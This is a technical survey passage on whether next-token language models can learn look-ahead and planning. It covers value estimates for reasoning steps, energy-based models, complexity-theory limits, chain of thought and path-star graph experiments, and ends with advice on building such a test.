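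These chains look better than typical ones because they all ended correctly. Suppose V is 0.5, and the model is equally likely to take a step that raises it to 0.8 or one that lowers it to 0.2. Over all chains, the average V stays at 0.5. But 80% of the correct chains took the better step, so their average rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average over correct chains never falls. A rising average therefore does not show that the model could distinguish good steps from bad ones.

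They also built chains by generating several candidate pieces at a time, estimating V after each and keeping the one with the highest estimate. V rose much more steadily in these chains. The models could propose helpful steps, and choosing among them worked when the choice relied on an answer key.

Other studies also find that the chance of success can change suddenly. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) found sharp drops at single tokens, and that removing such a token could restore a model's performance. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), most of a model's self-corrections had little effect on its chance of success, some lowered it, and a few raised it greatly. A sharp fall can sometimes be reversed. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that in over 20% of failed attempts, the model could still reach a correct solution from the last valid step.

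### Giving a partial chain to a weaker model

If a sharp rise in V comes from a real insight, it should help other models too. Bachmann and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-0.6B the beginning of chains written by the much larger Qwen3-32B. The small model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems rose considerably with only the first 20% of a chain, and it solved problems it had previously failed. Chains from GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, also helped, though somewhat less.

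Li and Goyal got a much weaker result. They used only problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, and gave it between 20% and 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On a set of maths problems that were this hard for all ten models tested, no model solved more than 9.2%. On sets chosen separately for each model, the highest figure was 35%. The other study averaged over a whole competition, which included problems that the weaker model could sometimes solve without help, so the two studies measured different things. Li and Goyal also warn that partial reasoning may already contain the answer, as most of theirs did for programming tasks, so a weaker model can succeed by copying it. Part of what raises V for one model therefore carries over to another, but how much carries over on very hard problems is uncertain.

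### How accurate a judge of changes must be

A model can predict V well without being able to predict the effect of any step. Bulut showed how easily this can happen, using 192,315 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. He scored each solution only by whether other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. A randomly chosen correct solution scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 87% of the time, counting ties as half. The score measures how hard the problem is and uses no information about the solution itself, so it would give every step an effect of zero. A fair test therefore has to compare changes within the same problem.

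Even a judge that does respond to the change can be less useful than its accuracy suggests, because most changes may not help. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 changes, of which 5% help, and a judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds:

| | Number | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that help | 50 | 45 |
| Changes that do not help | 950 | 95 |

The judge accepts 140 changes, but only 45 (32%) help. If the other 95 are harmless, the solver still makes progress. But if each does as much harm as a helpful change does good, the solver ends up worse off than if it had changed nothing. To raise the share of accepted changes that help to 90%, while still accepting 90% of the helpful ones, the judge could accept only about one in 190 of the others.

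Better proposals also increase the share of accepted changes that are good. With the same judge, that share would be 69% if 20% of the proposed changes were good, and 90% if 50% were. The 5% figure is only an illustration. The real share of good proposals varies widely, for example between a careful repair and an evolutionary search that tries many random edits.

In chains of thought, important steps can be rarer still. Du and colleagues found that only about 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode had a consequential effect, positive or negative. They measured each step's effect on the chance of reaching the chain's own final answer, which equals the chance of success when that answer is correct. In one correct solution, a remark that a point's coordinates might be wrong raised this chance from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to find a sign error. A similar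 earlier remark, that there might be an error in the setup, had no effect.

Language models had trouble identifying consequential steps. Du and colleagues trained several models to predict each step's effect, then examined the 0.5% of steps that each model rated most important. Only 8% to 16% of these steps were consequential in solutions that ended correctly, compared with 55% to 60% in solutions that ended incorrectly. The second rate may be higher because many of the top-rated steps in incorrect solutions simply stated the wrong final answer, which is easy to spot.

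A second check can greatly increase the share of accepted changes that help. Suppose another judge with the same 90% accuracy examines the 140 accepted changes, and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. On average, it accepts 40.5 of the 45 good changes and 9.5 of the 95 others. Of the changes that pass both checks, 81% help, but the two checks together reject nearly a fifth of the original 50 good ones. A third independent check would raise the share that help to about 97%.

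The improvement depends on the two judges making their errors independently. If the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it accepts all 140 changes, and the share of accepted changes that help stays at 32%. If it repeats the first judge's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half, 45% of the changes that pass both checks help. Even if it repeats only one verdict in ten, the share falls from 81% to 69%.

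Asking the same model twice removes some random mistakes, but not those that come from a tempting wrong idea, such as the ten-cent answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. Two different models may share these mistakes if they learned from much of the same text. Running tests on code is a more independent check, because the results don't depend on how convincing the code looks. But if the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding of the task.

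## What a next-token predictor can compute in principle

Some critics think that a next-token predictor cannot plan because it writes from left to right, one token at a time. Defenders reply that any distribution over texts can be generated this way. Each side relies on a short calculation that leaves out training.

### The chain rule and snowballing errors

The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of a whole text into next-token probabilities:

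p(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule holds for every distribution over texts, including one that gives all its probability to correct proofs. So for any distribution over texts, there is a next-token predictor whose samples follow it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes this as the most tempting defence of next-token prediction.

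The usual reply, which they trace to the computer scientist Yann LeCun among others, is that small errors compound. The arithmetic is the same as for the 200-step solutions discussed earlier. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. As before, this calculation leaves out the possibility of recovering from an error. It also assumes that only one wording is acceptable.

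Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a model that makes such errors may still have learned a good plan and only fail to carry it out. A program around the model could detect errors and go back. Suppose it checks every block of 20 tokens and has the model rewrite any block that contains an error. Each block is correct with probability 0.82, so the model writes about 245 tokens on average to produce a correct text of 200 tokens. It would write about 1,500 if the program checked only finished texts and started again after each failure. This reduction depends on recognising a bad block, which is the ability in dispute.

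The chain rule shows that a suitable predictor exists, and the snowballing argument assumes a predictor that is 99% accurate. Neither shows whether training on text produces an accurate predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that for some tasks it does not, based on a path-finding experiment described in the next section.

### Why exact prediction involves look-ahead

Suppose a language has only two tokens, A and B, and every text is two tokens long. Each weight below is the number of times a text occurs in a collection of 18 texts.

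| Text | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 8 | 8/18 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 5 | 5/18 |
| BB | 5 | 5/18 |

The exact probability that a text begins with A is (8 + 0)/18, or 0.44, and the probability that it begins with B is (5 + 5)/18, or 0.56. Each probability is a sum over all possible continuations, so in that sense an ideal predictor has to look ahead to give the next token the right probability.

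A predictor can take account of every possible continuation without finding the most probable one. The most probable text is AA, but the most probable first token is B, so a program that always picked the most probable token would start with B and end up with a text less probable than AA.

A model can also learn the proportions 8 to 10 without carrying out the sum, from how often texts begin with each letter. Counting fails when the context is new, as with an unfamiliar problem, so the model must then reach the same number another way. It cannot list all the possible continuations, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ of them.

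These sums bear directly on problem solving if the texts are correct solutions. Suppose a writer makes many attempts at a problem and someone keeps only those that succeed. By Bayes' rule, an exact predictor of the remaining texts gives a step *a*, after a partial solution *s*, the probability

(the writer's probability of *a*) × V(*s* with *a* added) / V(*s*),

where V is the writer's chance of success. The sliding-tile puzzle from the previous section is an example. For someone limited to six random moves, sliding the 8 right raised the chance of solving it from 1/432 to 1/216. Among that person's successful attempts, the share that begin with the 8 is ½ × (1/216)/(1/432) = 1. An exact predictor of those attempts would therefore always slide the 8 first, even though the mover chose blindly and the move takes a tile out of its place.

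So the next-token probabilities for correct solutions reflect how each step affects the chance of reaching a correct solution. That information comes from the removal of failed solutions from the text. An exact predictor of unfiltered text would also take into account what comes later, but that would be whatever people tend to write, including their mistakes.

### Energy-based models and the soft Bellman equation

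An energy-based model scores a text as a whole. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the standard definition:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

E(x) is the energy, a number that is lower for more plausible texts. Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible texts, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The energy can depend on how the end of a text fits its beginning, so look-ahead is built in. But Z is usually impossible to calculate, which makes such a model hard to train and sample from.

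Any next-token model is also an energy-based model, because the negative logarithms of its token probabilities add up to an energy. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give an exact conversion in both directions. They use scores for which higher is better, the reverse of energy, and write the score of a text as a sum of scores *r* for its tokens. The equivalent next-token model has these raw scores *q*, which go into the softmax:

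q(s, a) = r(s, a) + W(s with a added)

W(s) = log Σ exp q(s, b), summing over every token b

If *a* ends the text, the W term drops out. W(*s*) is the logarithm of the total weight of all the ways to finish *s*. In the example with A and B, let the first token have a score of 0 and let the second carry the logarithm of the text's weight. Then W is log 8, or 2.08, after A and log 10, or 2.30, after B. Softmax turns these into 8/18 and 10/18, as before. (The proof requires every text to have some probability, so the weight of 0 for AB is a limiting case.)

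The first formula is a form of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. In an ordinary Bellman equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the *best* continuation. That would give log 8 for A and log 5 for B, and favor A. The soft version sums over all the continuations, so B gains from having two good ones. Squaring the weights, which sharpens the distribution over whole texts, would favor A again, by 64 to 50.

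Blondel and colleagues use the conversion to defend teacher forcing, in which the model sees the true earlier tokens at each position. If the models can represent any function, a next-token model trained with teacher forcing has the same minimum loss as an energy-based model, and the two give the same distribution at that minimum. In tests on synthetic languages small enough to calculate Z exactly, both kinds of model approached the same minimum, and their losses fell at nearly the same rate. They conclude that next-token models fail to plan because they don't reach the minimum, not because the objective is wrong.

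That result is strong evidence against the claim that the training objective rules out look-ahead, but it leaves most of the practical difficulty in place. Converting a next-token model into an energy-based one takes work proportional to the length of the text, while the work for the reverse conversion grows exponentially. Training never performs the reverse conversion explicitly, but the finished network still has to output the right W from the earlier tokens alone. Blondel and colleagues call this a double burden, since *q* must contain both the score of the present token and the value of every possible continuation. Their proof that the two minima are equal ignores optimisation and approximation errors. They also show that when *q* is slightly wrong, the divergence between the two distributions is at most 2T times the largest error in *q*, where T is the maximum length, so the guarantee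 weakens as texts get longer.

### Texts that are easy to check and hard to predict

For some texts, no next-token model of reasonable size can come close to the ideal. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, consider texts made of a logical formula followed by an assignment of true and false that satisfies it. One such formula is

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or c).

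If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a valid text could continue with 101, meaning that *a* is true, *b* is false and *c* is true. Checking this takes one pass through the formula. The first two brackets are true because *a* is true, and the third is true because *c* is true.

Predicting the first digit is harder. If *a* were false, the first bracket would require *b* to be true and the second would require it to be false. So *a* must be true, and so must *c*, while *b* can be either. The only valid endings are 101 and 111. An exact predictor therefore gives the digit 1 a probability of 1 in the first and third positions and 0.5 in the second. No single bracket forces *a* to be true, so the predictor has to derive the contradiction about *b* before it outputs the first digit.

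Ruling out a first digit of 0 by brute force means trying four assignments here, but about 6 × 10²⁹ for a formula with 100 variables. Faster methods exist for many formulas, but nobody knows a method that is fast for all of them.

Exact next-token prediction is hard in general because a single prediction would settle whether any given formula has a solution, a famous hard problem known as satisfiability. We can show this by putting a new variable *z* first and taking the formula "not z, or the original formula". Setting *z* to 0 always works, while setting it to 1 works only if the original formula has a solution. An exact predictor therefore gives the digit 1 a probability above zero only when the original has a solution. For the formula above, eight valid endings begin with 0 and two with 1, so the probability of 1 is 0.2.

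Lin and colleagues turn this into a theorem that depends on an unproved assumption. P is the set of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the set of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. P/poly is the set of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with help from a stored string of polynomial length, with one string for each input length. The stored string stands for a network's weights, which may have taken any amount of training to find. Lin and colleagues assume that some NP problems lie outside P/poly. This assumption is stronger than the better-known conjecture that P and NP differ, but most experts believe it.

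Under this assumption, no next-token model can match the formula texts at every length unless its size or running time grows faster than any polynomial. More data and longer training don't help. For some easily checked texts, even approximating the nonzero probabilities to within a fixed factor is too hard. A softmax model gives every text a nonzero probability, and on these texts it must rank some invalid text at least as high as some valid one. A solver that used the model's probabilities to choose between candidates would sometimes choose wrongly, even though a short program could check each one.

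The theorem concerns the hardest cases as length grows, so it sets no limit on what a given model can do with formulas of 20 variables. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most easily checked kinds of text cause the same trouble. Nor would a different kind of model solve the formulas quickly, since the difficulty is in the problem. An energy-based model can represent the valid texts easily, because it only has to check them, but finding one may then take an exponential search. Lin and colleagues compare four kinds of model, each of which gives something up:

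| Kind of model | Moderate size | Quick to score a text | Quick to produce one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard next-token model | yes | yes | yes, but it cannot represent some easily checked texts |
| Energy-based model | yes | yes | no |
| Next-token model with hidden steps | yes | no | yes |
| Lookup table | no | yes | yes |

The hidden steps are symbols that the model writes before the visible text and the reader never sees. They must come first, since hidden symbols added at the end give the model no extra power. A model could, for example, use them to choose an assignment and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies, much as someone can choose two primes before writing down their product. This makes it easy to produce formulas that have solutions, but not to solve a formula that someone else has supplied.

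### What written steps add

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers and makes one pass through them for each token it writes, however difficult the problem. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates. Such circuits can do many operations in parallel but can't carry out a long sequence of dependent steps.

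Keeping track of shuffled objects is a standard example of what probably lies outside TC⁰. Suppose five cups start in the order ABCDE.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| swap the first and second | BACDE |
| move the last to the front | EBACD |
| swap the second and fourth | ECABD |

Someone who writes down the order after each instruction can work out the next order from the last one and a single new instruction. A transformer can do the same with a chain of thought. If it has to give the final order at once, its fixed number of layers must combine all the instructions, no matter how many there are. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that most experts think circuits in TC⁰ cannot compute the final order for arbitrarily long sequences, while a transformer can if the number of steps it writes grows in proportion to the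 length of the input.

The number of steps therefore acts as a resource, like time or memory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out what different amounts provide, under standard assumptions about complexity:

- If the steps grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little. The model still cannot decide, in general, whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.
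- If they grow in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of internal states.
- If they grow as a polynomial of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

A transformer that takes a polynomial number of steps can carry out any polynomial-time search or evaluation procedure, but it can't solve every satisfiability problem unless P equals NP. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model that many times would probably be impractical.

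The proofs typically have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including what the machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the earlier bounds on how many steps these simulations take. A transformer can use about *r* written steps to decide anything a Turing machine can decide in about *r* steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce *r* written steps on an input of length *n* in roughly r² + n² steps. If the number of written steps is unlimited, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. These results are for idealised transformers whose numerical precision increases slowly with length.

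### Why a possible procedure may go unlearned

Proofs of this kind show that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them, but not that training on text will find them. Training also does little to make a model write out the steps of a procedure if the training text leaves them out, as Newman complained finished work does.

The loss may also provide very little pressure to learn a procedure. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a yes-or-no question that only look-ahead can answer. Going from a 50% guess to certainty in the correct answer reduces the loss at that token by ln 2, or about 0.69, but reduces the average loss by only about 0.00007. A large model might still learn the procedure, but a smaller one could probably lower its loss more by learning common phrases.

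A shortcut can have the same effect. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that teacher forcing shows the model part of the true answer, which can make later tokens easy to predict without the reasoning that produced them. In the formula example, once the model has seen that *a* is true, it can predict *c* from the third bracket alone. Only the first digit requires reasoning about *b*.

### Energy-Based Transformers

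Some researchers have tried to build evaluation into the predictor itself. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, train a transformer that takes a context together with a proposed prediction and returns an energy. For language, the prediction is a set of probabilities for the next token. It starts out random, and the program improves it by gradient descent:

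new prediction = old prediction − step size × slope of the energy

The slope shows which small adjustments to the prediction would raise the energy, and the program adjusts the prediction in the opposite direction. For example, the energy (y − 3)² is lowest at y = 3. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.25, the prediction moves to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625. The program can take more steps for a difficult token, or start from several random predictions and keep the result with the lowest energy.

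Training still uses the ordinary next-token loss. The program runs the descent, compares the final prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights so that the descent would have ended closer to that token. Gladstone and colleagues also vary the number and size of the steps at random and add noise, so that the model learns sensible energies away from the most direct path. The random step sizes were essential. In a test on matching brackets, combining extra steps with a choice among several predictions improved the full model's results by 18.7%. The same combination improved results by only 0.2% when the model had been trained with a fixed step size.

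In tests against Transformer++, a strong standard design, the energy-based models improved up to 35% faster as data, model size and other quantities increased. Using more computation on each token, which Transformer++ cannot do, improved their results on unfamiliar text by as much as 29%. The benefit of keeping the best of five predictions also grew during training, from 4–8% to 10–14%.

In another comparison, the energy-based model had slightly higher perplexity on its training corpus but lower perplexity on three of four other sets of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

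| Text | Transformer++ | Energy-based |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | 31.36 | 33.43 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| Reading questions (SQuAD) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Elementary maths questions | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| Matching brackets | 131.5 | 125.3 |

These figures measure how well the models predict the text of maths problems, not how many problems they solve. Gladstone and colleagues reported perplexity because their models were too small to reach high accuracy on many of the tests. Their largest model had 800 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Training and running the models both take more computation than with an ordinary transformer, and training becomes unstable if the step settings are wrong. The method also struggles with data that have many distinct good answers.

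Gladstone and colleagues describe the energy as a verifier, arguing that checking a solution is usually easier than producing one. But the model learns its energies from the same text and with the same loss as any other predictor, so the descent is still a search for likely text. A low energy means that a token fits the context, and the wrong answer "ten cents" fits the bat-and-ball puzzle very well. The descent also improves one next-token prediction at a time and does not go back to change earlier tokens.

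In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) have since trained a related design with up to 1.03 billion parameters. The model uses descent to adjust an internal state, then predicts the next token from that state. By their own measurements, it had a lower prediction error than GPT-style models trained on the same number of tokens, and did better on most of 26 further tasks. Their listed settings use only one descent step, so the model does little searching before each token. They also matched the models on training tokens, not computation, and each descent step adds computation for every token.

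## Testing whether training on finished answers teaches look-ahead

A transformer can look ahead in principle, but training on finished answers may not teach it to. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the best-known test of this, a path-finding task in which only one token of each answer requires look-ahead. In their experiments, models trained in the ordinary way did no better than guessing at that token, although the same models learned the task easily when the answers were written backwards. Later researchers found ways to make the task learnable, and they disagree about what the original failure shows.

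### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node with several arms of equal length. This one has three arms of four nodes each:

```
40 → 12 → 71 → 8  → 33
40 → 65 → 27 → 90 → 5
40 → 19 → 54 → 3  → 88
```

The model doesn't see this drawing. Its prompt lists the twelve links in random order, followed by the start and the goal, which is always the end of an arm:

```
27 90 | 40 12 | 8 33 | 54 3 | 40 65 | 71 8 |
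19 54 | 90 5 | 12 71 | 40 19 | 3 88 | 65 27 / 40 5 =
```

The correct answer is the path `40 65 27 90 5`. The numbers are random labels that change with every graph, so a model cannot learn that 65 is usually a good choice.

The first token of the answer repeats the start. The second is 12, 65 or 19, and nothing near the start distinguishes them. The model could follow all three arms to their ends, but it is easier to work backwards from the goal, since only 90 leads to 5, only 27 leads to 90, and only 65 leads to 27. Either way, the model has to find later nodes before it writes 65. After that, each remaining node takes a single look-up.

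For a model that picks an arm at random and then follows it correctly, the chance of success, as defined earlier, is 1/3 at the start. It rises to 1 if the model writes 65 and falls to 0 if it writes 12 or 19, and none of the later steps changes it.

### The shortcut

During training, teacher forcing shows the model the true earlier tokens. When the model predicts 27, it already has the prompt and the correct answer up to 65, so it only needs to find the pair that begins with 65. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

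A model that uses this shortcut and guesses the arm has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, on the second token and almost none on the other four. Given the true earlier tokens, it predicts 87% of tokens correctly on average, but it produces only a third of the paths correctly. Because the shortcut works on every graph, more training data does not remove it.

The shortcut also removes easier steps that could help the model learn the hard token. A model that had to predict the whole path from the prompt alone could first learn to find 90, which is one look-up back from the goal, then 27, which is two, and then 65, which is three. Once the model can copy 90 and 27 from the links, predicting them no longer trains it to search backward.

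The only remaining training signal comes from the choice of arm, and partial progress towards that choice does not improve the prediction. Suppose the network could try ten operations at each of the three look-ups. Only one of the 1,000 combinations would find the right node, and a combination with two correct operations would do no better than guessing. For an arm of 19 nodes, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the search is much easier if a network already tends to repeat one operation, since it then has only ten possibilities to try.

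### Accuracy in the original experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models: a 12-layer transformer that started from scratch, GPT-2 Large (an older OpenAI model already trained on text), and Mamba (a recurrent network, not a transformer). In each experiment, they trained a model on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the share of test paths GPT-2 Large got right under different kinds of training. In the "first choice only" column, the model had to predict only the node after the start.

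| Graph | Guessing | Ordinary training | First choice only | Path reversed | Answer hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 4 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 19 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 arms of 4 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms of 4 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms of 4 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

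With ordinary training, the other two networks also stayed close to the guessing rate on graphs with up to ten arms. On those graphs, the models reproduced their training answers perfectly, so they must have memorised the first choices.

Reversing the path means training the model to write `5 90 27 65 40`. The model can then find each node with one look-up from the previous one, without making a choice. Networks trained this way succeed, which shows that they can read the prompt and follow the links.

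The last column shows Bachmann and Nagarajan's results with "teacherless" training. A model normally reads the answer tokens during training. They replaced these with copies of a dummy symbol but still trained the model to predict every node, so it had to work out several future tokens from the prompt alone. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as it would if it were searching backward from the goal. But the method was unreliable, as Mamba failed on every graph and the small transformer succeeded only on the smallest.

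To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained models a random first node. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Given the correct first node, the small transformer completed paths of length 40 almost perfectly, so this failure differs from the snowballing of small errors discussed earlier.

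Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a program placed around the model cannot recover a plan that the model never learned. That is true, but the program could still find the right path here by checking whether each path ended at the goal. On a graph with three arms, this would take three attempts on average. It would soon become impractical with many such choices in a row, as in a long solution.

They suspect that the same failure affects other tasks, such as writing a story whose ending explains an earlier betrayal. A model could learn to explain a betrayal already in the text without learning to plan one with the explanation in mind. They did not test this, but they found that a small transformer learned three-digit addition from fewer examples with teacherless training than with ordinary training, and from fewer still when the answer's digits were reversed.

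### Frydenlund's reply

The experiments show that one way of training on path-star graphs fails. They do not show that next-token prediction cannot teach the task, according to Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. He first confirmed the failure with small transformers and a fresh supply of graphs throughout training. Even a graph with two arms of four nodes, nine nodes in all, was too hard. He then found several changes that made small graphs learnable:

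- hiding or replacing some of the true answer tokens that the model reads in training;
- choosing the goal from anywhere along an arm instead of always using its end;
- mixing arms of different lengths;
- training on branching trees and testing on ordinary path-star graphs;
- training the model at each position to rank all the remaining nodes of the path in order.

Apart from the ranking method, these changes keep the next-token objective. Frydenlund argues that all of them help by breaking the task into easier parts. In the example above, the model would need only one look-up to find 65 if the goal were 27 instead of 5, and two if the goal were 90. A model that learns these cases has learned most of what it needs for the full arm. Moving the goal and mixing the lengths leave the copying shortcut available, so the shortcut alone cannot explain the failure.

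The order of the links also matters. A transformer that reads from left to right needs one rule for when "65 27" comes before "27 90" and another for when it comes after. Small graphs became learnable when Frydenlund changed only the order of the links, keeping those of each arm in sequence but still mixed with those of other arms.

He concludes that the original claim about next-token prediction is unfounded or at least very limited. His results refute the claim that the objective makes this task unlearnable. But every method he tried failed as the graphs grew, and success could depend on details of the setup. For example, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded when he moved the goal along the arm but otherwise kept close to the original setup. The changes also came from someone who knew how to divide the task. Ordinary text provides some of this help too, as when a textbook puts easy exercises before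 hard ones, but the training text may contain no easy versions of an unfamiliar problem.

Frydenlund also argues that the models struggle with tracing an arm, not with planning. In one experiment, he had models write out the first and last node of every arm before answering. They could identify the first node of an arm but usually could not connect it to the correct end, even though this required no choice, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. This is a useful correction to the idea that the models fail at choosing, but the failure still matters for judging changes, because a solver has to trace what follows from a step to tell whether it helps.

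### Search on more general graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that transformers can learn to search ahead if their training examples are varied enough. Their models received a network of one-way links, a start and a goal, and had to output only the next node on a route, with no partly revealed answer to copy from. Most of the models could also read the prompt in both directions, unlike an ordinary language model.

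Performance depended heavily on the training graphs. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues then built a training set with equal numbers of problems at each look-ahead distance, up to 20 steps, and without patterns that would let a model guess the route. A six-layer model trained on 883 million examples of graphs with at most 41 nodes became almost perfect. When the researchers limited training to distances of up to 12 steps, the model could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

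Their analysis of the trained networks suggests that each layer joins shorter routes into longer ones, so the distance covered can double with every layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a theoretical design with the same doubling. Five doublings would cover 32 steps, so a shortage of layers alone does not explain why models fail on arms of four nodes.

Larger graphs were harder to learn. With the network's size fixed, the chance that a training run would succeed fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. Making the network larger did not reliably reduce the training needed to learn graphs of 31 nodes, and models still had difficulty with larger graphs when allowed to write out their search. Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers bigger will probably not give them robust search, but they tested only small networks and acknowledge that much larger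 ones might behave differently.

### Training on more than the next token

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead is the most direct way to make it account for later steps, but it does not always work. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that, on a path-star graph with five arms and a path length of five, standard multi-token prediction failed even with four extra output heads, while training the model to put upcoming tokens in order gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and reports close to 100% accuracy on all the path-star graphs tested. Frydenlund advises against using this task to compare new methods because his much simpler changes also solve small graphs.

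Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, designed tasks with many correct answers. In one task, the model learns a hidden network of parent-child links from examples, then must produce new triplets of two children followed by their shared parent. They compare this to a joke about spies wearing sneakers, where the writer has to think of "sneakers" before asking what shoes spies wear. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, different from each other and absent from the training examples.

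Teacherless training gave Google's pretrained 2-billion-parameter Gemma model higher scores than next-token training did, and made it repeat fewer training examples. Next-token training did not collapse as it does on path-star graphs, but Nagarajan and colleagues describe it as learning the tasks inefficiently and with mediocre results. These tasks require looking ahead only two tokens, so next-token training can do poorly even without a long chain of look-ups.

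Reversing the answer also cannot make every task easier to learn. Putting the parent first helps with the triplets, but another task asks for three nodes that are all linked to each other. In any order, the model has to start with a node from a triangle it has not yet written.

A different method, which Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) call latent look-ahead in *Thinking into the Future*, lets the model look ahead before it outputs a token. At a chosen point, the program feeds the network's internal state back into it several times instead of producing a visible token. Training makes each of these hidden steps predict one of the upcoming tokens. Each step can also use information from the others, so a conclusion about a later token can change the prediction of the next one. In a small Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might seem to allow either 1 or 3. If the model works out that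 a later cell in the same row has to be 3, it can predict 1 for the first cell.

The main comparison used a two-layer transformer trained from scratch. The "pause" version had the same number of extra tokens but was not trained to predict the future with them.

| Task | Next-token training | Pause tokens | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
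| Finding which of two nodes is reachable | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The improvement on the larger Sudoku is substantial, but the three-point gain on mazes could easily be due to chance, because it comes from about 200 test mazes. Extra depth did not explain the Sudoku results, since an ordinary 32-layer model reached only 80.0% on the small puzzles. But when Noci and colleagues added the method to two language models already trained on text, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the results on maths and logic were mixed and, overall, about the same as with ordinary training.

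### Building a test for another model

A path-star test is easy to build because a short program can generate the graphs and check the answers. The arms must have equal lengths, the labels and the order of the links must be random, and no test graph may appear in the training data. The tester should measure the first choice and the whole path separately, because accuracy averaged over tokens would hide a failure at the first choice, as the 87% in the earlier example shows. With three arms and 1,000 test graphs, guessing will usually score between about 30% and 36%, so a result of 35% is not evidence of look-ahead.

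The arms need at least three nodes to be useful, because with two, the first choice is the node linked to the goal. The tester should increase the length one node at a time and repeat each experiment from several random starting weights. The test means little if the model cannot reproduce its training answers, because it has not been trained enough. The tester should turn off chain of thought if the model can use it, because a model that writes the path backwards before answering doesn't need hidden look-ahead.

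A low score on the ordinary version has several possible causes. Changing one thing at a time helps to separate them:

| Result | Likely cause of the original failure |
|---|---|
| Reversed paths succeed | The network can follow links, but the order of the answer requires look-ahead that it has not learned |
| Hiding the true answer in training succeeds | Teacher forcing let the model copy later nodes instead of learning from them |
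| Adding shorter arms succeeds with the same objective | The training data lacked easier cases |
| Keeping each arm's links in order succeeds | Left-to-right reading made the search harder to learn |
| Every version fails | The model may be too small, the format unsuitable or the training too short |

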